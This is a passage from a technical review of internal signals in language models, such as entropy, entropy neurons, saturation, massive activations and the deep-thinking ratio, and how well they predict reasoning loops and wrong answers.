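Detecting a loop before the text repeats would be more useful than detecting it afterward. *Circular Reasoning* found that loops of statements often follow frequent use of high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, these words were most common just before the repetition began. Entropy would then rise and fall repeatedly as the model restarts its argument, and collapse only when the model begins to copy its earlier text. A monitor that checks only for low entropy would miss the earlier stage.

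The paper therefore trained a classifier on hidden states and raised an alarm when its score stayed high over several sentences. Across eight open models, this method predicted 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, typically about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal traces.

The test used LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as calculating long decimals or solving logical paradoxes. The 14-billion-parameter model produced statement loops on 37 per cent of these problems, but on only 6.25 per cent of the general graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA. At the lower rate, a detector that caught 76 per cent of loops and raised false alarms on 28 per cent of other traces would be right in only about 15 per cent of its alarms, so stopping a trace at every alarm would mostly interrupt reasoning that was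 not going to loop.

Loop rates also vary widely between models. On LoopBench, the total loop rate was 62 per cent for the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with about 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking turned on. Most of the closed models' loops consisted of numbers.

### When "wait" becomes predictable

A reasoning model can also waste its token budget by repeatedly checking its work, even without repeating whole sentences. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "thinking trap" in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*. They analysed 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Incorrect responses contained twice as many "thinking tokens", such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", as correct ones. They did not adjust this count for response length.

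In responses with many uses of "wait", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote it. If only one other token were possible, that probability would give an entropy of about 0.37 nats, well below the threshold that Wang and colleagues used for a fork. The model can therefore write "wait" almost automatically, even though the word looks like a sign of doubt.

Measuring a word's probability only where the model wrote it makes the model look more confident than it is. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.9 at ten positions in a text and 0.1 at the other ninety. The model will write it about nine times in each group, so its average probability where it appears is about 0.5. Its average over all 100 positions is 0.18.

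The sample is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Ding and colleagues took 492 uses of "wait" from the 100 responses that contained it most often, or about five per response. But they report an average of 106 thinking tokens per response, 37 per cent of them "wait". At that rate, an average response would contain nearly 40 uses, and the 100 responses with the most would contain more.

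Their insertion experiment gives better evidence that the word reinforces itself. They inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, then measured the word's probability over the next 20 positions. It rose about a hundredfold. The resulting probability could still be low, since a hundredfold rise from 0.001 per cent reaches only 0.1 per cent, but the effect can build up over a response with dozens of opportunities to write "wait".

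*Circular Reasoning* treats "Wait" as a high-entropy word, while Ding and colleagues find it highly predictable. This may be because the model is uncertain when it first questions its work and then falls into a routine of doing so. The studies also used different models, and neither tracked the entropy of "wait" from its first use to its last in the same trace.

When Ding and colleagues suppressed thinking tokens on MATH-500, the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response and its accuracy hardly changed. The share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86 to 37 per cent. If the total number of failures stayed about the same, other kinds of error must have increased, presumably because many responses that had gone on too long now ended in a wrong answer.

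### Policy entropy collapse

Low entropy means something different in a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. In this field, a "policy" is the model's way of choosing what to do next, and policy entropy is its average token entropy over a set of training problems. Policy entropy collapse is a fall in this average during training. It affects the model's later responses in general, while the entropy collapse in a loop happens within a single response.

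Entropy falls because this training makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable. If a token's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and there is one alternative, the entropy at that position falls from 0.61 to 0.33 nats. The model then writes that token more often and tries alternatives less often, so later updates tend to strengthen the same choice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens from responses that scored better than average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one such run, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The paper treats this as a practical warning sign during training.

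Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied the fall across eleven open models from four families in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and policy entropy $H$ fitted a simple formula, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) also gives:

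$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to a training run. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 1.6$ and entropy starts at 0.3 nats. Performance then starts at 0.25, rises to about 0.52 when 73 per cent of the entropy has gone, and reaches 0.60 when entropy is zero. The formula implies a ceiling of $b - a$, which the model approaches as it runs out of alternatives to try. In this example, 76 per cent of the gain comes with the first 73 per cent of the fall in entropy, as in the reported average.

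The formula describes how performance and entropy change together during training. It doesn't show that lowering entropy makes a model better, since both could simply change as training proceeds. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library verl, reports that two of Cui and colleagues' methods for limiting the collapse outperformed GRPO, a common training algorithm, by an average of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

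But preserving entropy does not always help. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares training methods, one of which drove entropy close to zero early in training. Its models still solved 61 per cent of MATH-500 problems at 3 billion parameters and 71 per cent at 7 billion, where the best result was 77.2 per cent. The accuracy of a model trained with another method fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps, as its responses grew to the maximum length and almost none included a final answer in the required format.

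*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps explain why a model can remain accurate after its entropy collapses. Policy entropy was strongly associated with pass@32, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, but it had no clear upward or downward relation with mean@32, the average accuracy of those attempts.

Suppose two models both have a mean@32 of 40 per cent. One has a 40 per cent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, so it will almost certainly solve every problem at least once in 32 attempts. The other always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 40 per cent of them, so its pass@32 is also 40 per cent. On the other 60 per cent, all 32 samples agree on a wrong answer. Self-consistency can't detect these errors, and token entropy may be close to zero throughout.

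Few trained models are that extreme, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also more miscalibrated, with a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on rewards can make a model more confident in a habit that worked on other problems, even when it does not work on this one. A low-entropy threshold set before training may then class most of the trained model's tokens as confident, including many in wrong answers.

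## How activations set the output entropy, and what "saturation" can mean

Entropy can change while the ranking of possible next tokens stays the same. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of about 0.83 nats. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 lowers it to about 0.44, and halving them to 1, 0.5 and 0 raises it to about 1.02. Greedy decoding would select the same token in all three cases, but sampling would select a different token more often when the entropy is higher.

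Temperature rescales the logits in this way after the model computes them. The model's own layers can have the same effect, because the final normalization divides the hidden state by a number that depends on that state.

### How the final normalization rescales the logits

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the hidden state's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, leaves out the subtraction. Both also apply learned weights, but these are fixed after training. Without them, the logits are:

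$$z = \frac{1}{s}\,W_U\,\bar{h}_L$$

Here $\bar{h}_L$ is the final hidden state after any mean subtraction, and $s$ is the scale that the normalization divides by. Multiplying the hidden state by ten also multiplies $s$ by ten, so the logits stay the same. Entropy depends instead on how much of the hidden state lies in directions that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns into differences between logits.

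Suppose a hidden state has two perpendicular parts. The first has length 3 and determines the logits. The second has length 4, and the unembedding matrix maps it to almost nothing. The total length is 5, so scaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. If the last feed-forward block lengthens the second part to about 9.5, the total length becomes about 10, and scaling shrinks the first part to 0.3 instead. Every logit halves, and the entropy in the example above rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats.

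If such an addition changes the scale from $s$ to $s'$, it has the same effect on the logits as a sampling temperature of $s'/s$, which is 2 in this example.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

A neuron in a feed-forward block computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalized large weights in these models, so a neuron that still had them was probably useful. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model had the 15th-largest weights, but its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's.

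To test the neuron's effect, Gurnee and colleagues set its activation to a series of fixed values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the normalization scale and raised the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. A second neuron, whose output vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction, lowered both the scale and the entropy. They called the first kind "entropy neurons" and the second "anti-entropy neurons".

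Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that setting an activation by hand shows only what a neuron can do, which may differ from its effect on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which a higher activation lowered the entropy.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary web text with an ablation, an experiment that removes a neuron's normal contribution:

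1. They recorded the model's loss at each token, which is the negative log-probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
2. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and let the normalization recalculate its scale. The change in loss is the neuron's total effect.
3. They repeated the replacement but held the scale at its original value. The remaining change in loss is the direct effect.

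If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, normalization accounts for 80 per cent of the neuron's effect. In GPT-2 Small, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect for six entropy neurons, but the two hardly differed for 100 random neurons. Normalization accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models.

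Stolfo and colleagues also found that the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 Small reduces about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state almost to zero. They call these directions an "effective null space". The entropy neurons add almost exclusively to these directions, which makes the hidden state longer without directly favouring any token.

The strongest of these neurons seems to limit the model's confidence on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, and entropy fell during the second copy, as expected. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70 per cent more. On web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

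Near-zero entropy in a reasoning loop might therefore mean that this kind of compensation has failed or become too weak. This is a guess, since one repetition in GPT-2 Small is very different from the twentieth copy of a sentence in a reasoning model.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second type, "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. This moves the prediction towards or away from these overall frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. Unlike a pure rescaling, it can change the ranking of tokens.

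### How separate confidence is from content

If entropy neurons work through normalization, removing it should disable them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the changing scale in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and briefly trained the model after each replacement. This disabled the entropy neurons, but the loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03, so the mechanism matters little for predicting text on average.

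*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a similar result for directions in the hidden state that do not belong to any single neuron. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many learned directions, and several of these directions were in the effective null space. Removing one of those changed the entropy, but by less when the RMSNorm scale was held fixed. Removing some of the others had a negligible effect.

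Other results suggest that the separation between confidence and content is incomplete. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy the false statement, answer from its training, or do neither. The team then set a few entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activations.

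When Phi-1.5 had neither copied the statement nor answered from its training, 2.5 per cent of its answers switched to copying, compared with 0.3 per cent when the researchers averaged random neurons instead. When it had answered from its training, only 0.4 per cent of answers switched, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. The figures that Tighidet and colleagues highlight for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B range from 2 to 6.2 per cent. These shares are small, but because the models used greedy decoding, rescaling the logits alone would not have changed any answer.

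Work on the unembedding matrix offers a possible explanation. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final hidden state of ten open models along the 5 per cent of directions that the matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted distribution several times as much.

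This can happen because most logits belong to tokens with almost no chance of selection. If the two leading tokens have logits of 10.0 and 9.9, a change of 0.2 in the gap between them can reverse their order. Xu found that the least amplified directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading tokens.

This does not overturn the account of entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues' null space contains only the lowest 1 to 2 per cent of directions, and the changes in Xu's experiment had a larger effect than random ones in only 47 to 68 per cent of the documents. An entropy neuron might therefore usually preserve the order of the leading tokens but occasionally change which one ranks first when they are close. That would fit the few changed answers that Tighidet and colleagues observed.

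*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and concluded that entropy neurons could not account for the differences in confidence between them.

An entropy spike can have two causes, and a monitor that uses only an entropy threshold can't distinguish them. The leading candidates may have become more evenly matched, or the normalization scale may have grown and flattened the whole distribution without changing the order of the candidates. Recalculating each token's entropy with the scale held at a typical value would help to separate the two causes. Stolfo and colleagues left reasoning tasks to future work, so it remains unclear how many spikes in reasoning traces come from rescaling.

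### Activation functions with and without a ceiling

"Activation saturation" suggests that neurons have reached a maximum and can no longer respond. The term suited older networks that used functions such as tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. A tanh neuron is saturated when its input is so far from zero that further changes hardly affect its output. Researchers can measure saturation as the share of neurons whose output is, for example, above 0.99 or below −0.99.

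Most current language models use activation functions without an upper limit. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. SiLU multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| Input | tanh | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −4 | −0.999 | 0.000 | −0.072 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 4.000 | 3.928 |
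| 40 | 1.000 | 40.000 | 40.000 |

For large positive inputs, GELU and SiLU return the input. They flatten only on the negative side, where the output is close to zero, so a "saturated" GELU neuron would be one that is switched off.

SwiGLU, which Llama and Qwen models use, grows even faster because it multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If both sums double from 10 to 20, the product rises from about 100 to about 400. Calling a modern model's neurons "saturated" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies what has reached a limit.

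One exception is Dynamic Tanh, which Baroni and colleagues mention. It replaces normalization with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ sets the steepness, so a model that uses it would have values that could saturate in the original sense.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, apply the term to a whole network. For a network $f$ with input $x$ and weights $\theta$, they define the saturated network as the limit when a common multiplier $c$ on all the weights grows without bound:

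$$sf(x;\theta) = \lim_{c\to\infty} f(x;c\theta)$$

In this limit, tanh becomes a step from −1 to 1. GELU still has no ceiling, but its smooth bend near zero becomes a sharp corner. Researchers use the saturated network as a theoretical tool because it is simple enough to analyse mathematically. It helps them work out what kinds of pattern a transformer can recognize, such as a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's.

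Merrill and colleagues estimated how close real models come to this limit. They multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the new hidden states with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On 100 ordinary sentences, the similarity in the last layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Untrained versions of these models had similarities close to zero, except for T5. Small transformers with 38 million parameters reached 1.00 after training.

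High saturation was therefore a normal result of training, during which the weights grow. Merrill and colleagues did not test whether saturation differs between right and wrong answers, and their models do not write reasoning traces. The small transformers had an average saturation of 1.00, which would leave almost no variation for a detector to use.

### Attention concentrated on one position

The softmax in an attention head can saturate. The head calculates a score for each position it can read, and the softmax turns these scores into weights. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first position receives about 67 per cent of the weight. If the scores are ten times as large, it receives more than 99.99 per cent, and scaling them up further barely changes the weights. The largest weight, or the entropy of the weights, shows how close a head is to saturation.

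Merrill and colleagues' definition also covers heads that spread their attention, because saturated attention divides the weight equally between all positions that tie for the highest score. In their small models, most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number available. A head of the second type is saturated by their definition even though its attention is not concentrated.

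Concentrated attention can also mean that a head is contributing very little. Gurnee and colleagues note that many heads give nearly all their attention to the first token of a text, and suggest that this effectively turns the head off. For the median head in their GPT-2 Medium model, the vector that the head would add if it attended only to the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head gives 99 per cent of its attention to the first token and 1 per cent to an average token, its output is at most about 6 per cent as long as it would be if the head attended only to the average token.

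They also found neurons that seem to control this switch. When they removed one neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew. Heavy attention to one position may therefore be a normal way of leaving a head unused, rather than a sign that the model is stuck on something.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does use concentrated attention to detect errors. Its classifier, SinkProbe, uses scores for how strongly attention collects on particular tokens. The signal came mainly from tokens that also had unusually large value vectors, which a head combines according to its attention weights. This makes sense if attention to a token with a small value vector mostly switches the head off. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods in most of its tests,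 but these concern hallucinated answers, not the point where a reasoning trace goes wrong.

The closest evidence on reasoning comes from *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares hallucinated and truthful traces on mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts. In all three areas, later steps of hallucinated traces attended more to earlier steps that the study's internal score marked as abnormal. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that deleting an abandoned branch from a trace can improve what the model writes next.

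But this pattern concerns where attention goes, not how concentrated it is. A head could divide its attention evenly between five faulty steps or give all of it to one correct step. Neither study shows that attention saturating on a single position predicts a reasoning failure.

### Massive activations

A few values in a hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. Here an "activation" is one number in the hidden state, not the output of a neuron's activation function.

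In the Llama 2 7B example, at most four of about 40,000 values met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged suddenly in the second layer, stayed nearly constant through most of the network and shrank in the last few layers.

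Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five sets of short questions.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Removing these large values ruined both models, but replacing each with its average over other texts made almost no difference. The models depend on the values being large, but hardly on the small differences between texts. In Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation of the largest value across 100 texts was only about 6 per cent of its mean.

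This makes massive activations an unlikely warning sign, and none of the work described here links their size to wrong reasoning. The tests used short questions, so they do not rule out a change late in a long trace. Even so, a monitor that flagged very large values would mostly detect the first token and some punctuation.

Massive activations also help explain concentrated attention. After they appeared in Llama 2 7B, attention concentrated on the two tokens that had them. A monitor that measured both massive activations and attention concentration would therefore partly count the same thing twice.

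"Saturation" is also a misleading name for these values because of how they arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one value in the input to a particular feed-forward block. When that value rises above a certain level in some models, or falls below one in others, the block's output approaches a quadratic function, so it grows rapidly instead of levelling off as a saturated function would.

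Very large activations can still exceed the limit of the computer's number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how values in Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store, which is about 65,500. The computer then recorded them as infinite, which made the model's calculations unstable. A format with a wider range avoids this limit.

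### Saturation across layers and during training

Two other uses of "saturation" do not refer to activation size. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) use "saturation event", a term from earlier work, for the layer after which the model's top prediction stays the same. They find it by applying the logit lens to each layer and noting where the top token stops changing.

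In one example from GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked token was fixed as "toy" from layer 44, the second as "ball" from layer 45 and the third as "ribbon" from layer 46. Later layers can therefore still change the other probabilities, and with them the entropy, after the top token is fixed. Settling depth is a related measure that compares whole distributions, not just the top token.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, use "saturation" to mean that the performance of some small models drops late in training and then stays flat. Researchers can detect this pattern by testing saved versions of the model at regular intervals.

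Godey and colleagues attribute it to the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the next-token distributions that a model can produce when its hidden state has few dimensions. As an extreme example, suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and three tokens A, B and C have fixed weights of 2, 1 and 0 in the unembedding matrix. Their logits are $2h$, $h$ and 0. A is the most probable token when $h$ is positive, and C is when $h$ is negative. No value of $h$ makes B the most probable, even when B is the right next token.

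Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they must choose between tens of thousands of tokens in many different contexts. Godey and colleagues found that models with fewer than 1,000 dimensions tend to develop degenerate hidden states late in training, which lowers their performance. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. This kind of saturation can make a model worse in general, but it is a property of the trained model and does not show which answers are wrong.

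## Predictions that stop changing early in the layers

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a saturation event, where a model's top prediction becomes fixed before the last layer, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They projected the hidden state onto the vocabulary before and after each feed-forward block to find the block that permanently moved the model's eventual choice into first place. In their illustration, "dog" rises from third place to first, overtaking "cow" and "cat", and stays there through the last layer.

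Geva and colleagues built a rule that detects a saturation event and skips the remaining layers, which saved about a fifth of the computation in a 16-layer model. The shortened run gave the same token as the full model 94.1 per cent of the time, though the full model's token may itself be wrong. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) also shows saturation events in two Llama 3 models, so they are not limited to older networks.

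### The order in which top tokens settle

The "toy", "ball", "ribbon" example in the previous section fits a wider pattern. Lioubashevski and colleagues analysed 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and identified the layer at which the token in each of the top five ranks stopped changing. The top token tended to settle first, then the second, then the third.

The tendency is modest. The average score was 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, where ties count against the expected order, so about 59 per cent of pairs settled in the expected order. The analysis also left out every token whose top prediction was still changing in the last 15 per cent of layers.

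Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model first completes the task of choosing its top token, then switches to the task of choosing the second-ranked token. To test this, they took the hidden state from a position where the top token had just settled and inserted it at a position where the top token would have settled much later. The top token at the second position often settled immediately. However, they had chosen pairs of positions with the same final prediction, so the inserted state already ranked the right token first. The result could be the same if the state carried only that prediction and no signal to switch tasks.

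An untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also showed some ordering, with a score of 0.082, so part of the effect comes from the architecture or from ranking itself. Ranking could contribute because the top token can lose its position only to a token below it, while the second token can lose its position to one above or below.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues used settling to score whole reasoning traces. They assume that a token whose prediction settles early needed little computation, and that one whose prediction keeps changing into the last layers needed more. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens of the second kind:

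1. For each token $t$, apply the logit lens at every layer $\ell$ to get a provisional distribution.
2. Calculate $D_{t,\ell}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between that distribution and the last layer's.
3. Keep a running minimum, the lowest divergence at any layer so far.
4. Record the settling depth $c_t$, the first layer at which the running minimum is 0.5 or less.
5. Count the token as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the $L$ layers, and divide the count by the number of tokens $T$.

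$$c_t = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j \le \ell} D_{t,j} \le 0.5\Big\} \qquad \text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L \rceil\big]$$

Chen and colleagues must measure the divergence in bits, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75, which is above the maximum of 0.69 nats. The maximum in bits is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 bits equals about 0.35 nats.

Suppose a model has ten layers and the last one gives the chosen token a probability of 1. The divergence at an earlier layer then depends only on the probability $q$ that this layer gives to the same token:

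$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log_2\frac{2}{1+q} + q\log_2\frac{2q}{1+q} + 1 - q\right]$$

The table follows two invented tokens, the word "and" and the number "13" after an equals sign.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and": probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "and": divergence | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
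| "and": running minimum | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "13": probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "13": divergence and running minimum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0 |

"And" settles at layer 3 and "13" at layer 9. The threshold is layer 9 (0.85 × 10 = 8.5, rounded up), so only "13" counts as a deep-thinking token. If 30 tokens in a trace of 200 settled at layer 9 or 10, the ratio would be 15 per cent.

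The invented tokens resemble those in a real answer from GPT-OSS-120B, where Chen and colleagues saw words such as "and" and "is" settle in early layers, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late ones. The number "13" appeared in earlier layers after the model had already written it.

Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum to make the definition of settling strict, but it doesn't change the settling depth, because the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence. In the table, "and" counts as settled at layer 3 even though its divergence rises above the threshold again at layer 4. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) require the divergence to stay below the threshold at all later layers, which would move "and" to layer 5.

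A threshold of 0.5 is also quite permissive. If the last layer gives one token all the probability, an earlier layer counts as close enough once it gives that token about 0.3, even if another token has the remaining 0.7. A token can therefore "settle" before its saturation event. A model could even split the probability equally between two answers until the last layer and then put all of it on one. The divergence before the last layer would be only 0.31 bits, so the measure would miss the late change.

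### Correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at three levels of reasoning effort, plus DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant wrote 25 responses to every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA Diamond. As with mean entropy, the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy.

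The deep-thinking ratio had an average correlation of 0.687 over the 32 combinations. Self-certainty reached 0.605, low mean entropy 0.571 and mean log-probability 0.527. Shortness, which rates responses with fewer tokens as better, reached 0.594. Each cell in the table gives the correlation for the deep-thinking ratio first, then the one for shortness.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
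|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 0.840 / 0.166 | 0.930 / −0.504 | 0.305 / −0.871 | 0.976 / −0.682 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.715 / 0.680 | 0.862 / 0.365 | 0.941 / 0.793 | 0.795 / 0.340 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.905 / 0.755 | 0.796 / 0.961 | 0.972 / 0.967 | 0.845 / 0.970 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.730 / 0.655 | 0.373 / 0.689 | 0.689 / 0.634 | 0.935 / 0.602 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | −0.192 / 0.827 | 0.161 / 0.757 | 0.247 / 0.668 | 0.718 / 0.847 |
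| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.824 / 0.989 | 0.610 / 0.385 | 0.932 / 0.352 | 0.962 / 0.794 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.430 / 0.987 | 0.974 / 0.973 | 0.902 / 0.866 | 0.885 / 0.930 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.657 / 0.869 | 0.855 / 0.663 | 0.911 / 0.950 | 0.828 / 0.634 |

The ratio had a negative correlation in two of the 32 cells, compared with three each for self-certainty and shortness and four for low entropy. It also worked for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on HMMT 2025, where low entropy had failed badly. But on AIME 2024, the same model's responses were less accurate when more of their tokens settled late.

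The deep-thinking ratio's advantage over response shortness depends heavily on one model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which tended to do better with longer responses on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, the average correlation is about 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio.

Correlations over five groups also look much stronger than the same relationship between single responses. If the groups' accuracies are 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 per cent and their scores are evenly spaced, the correlation is 1. Yet a monitor given only each response's group would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.52. Chen and colleagues report no AUROC and do not state whether a group mixes responses to different questions. If it does, some of the correlation could reflect which questions were easy.

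Some of the baseline figures are also puzzling. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, so log-probability and negative perplexity rank the responses in the same order and should produce the same five groups. But for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.616 for log-probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity. A few responses with extreme perplexities might explain the difference, but so might a calculation error.

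The correlation also depends on the measure used to compare layers. In a test of GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, it was 0.869 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a related but asymmetric measure. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the numerical instability of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Comparing the hidden states directly by cosine similarity gave a correlation of 0.633 on AIME 2025 and only 0.172 on HMMT.

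### Late-settling tokens and response length

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens whose predictions settle late in the layers, so adding easy text lowers it. Chen and colleagues show two responses to the same AIME geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 per cent. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent, and it ends with the model giving up and writing a placeholder answer. By these figures, the wrong response has the lower ratio even though it contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, compared with about 710 in the correct one.

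GPT-OSS-120B also had a lower deep-thinking ratio at higher reasoning effort, even though it was more accurate on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens instead of more layers, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes.

Within one mode, the main test is whether the ratio still predicts accuracy among responses of similar length to the same question. Chen and colleagues compare the ratio with length but do not test it this way. The same concern applies to other scores. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) concludes that much of what one confidence-based filtering method detects is response length.

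### Selecting responses with Think@n

Think@n uses the ratio to choose which responses a model finishes. The model starts 48 responses to a problem, and Think@n calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each. It then stops the half with the lowest ratios and takes a majority vote among the answers from the other 24.

The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary vote over all 48 responses, a vote over the shortest half, and a vote over the half with the highest self-certainty in the first 50 tokens.

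| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Shortest half | Self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
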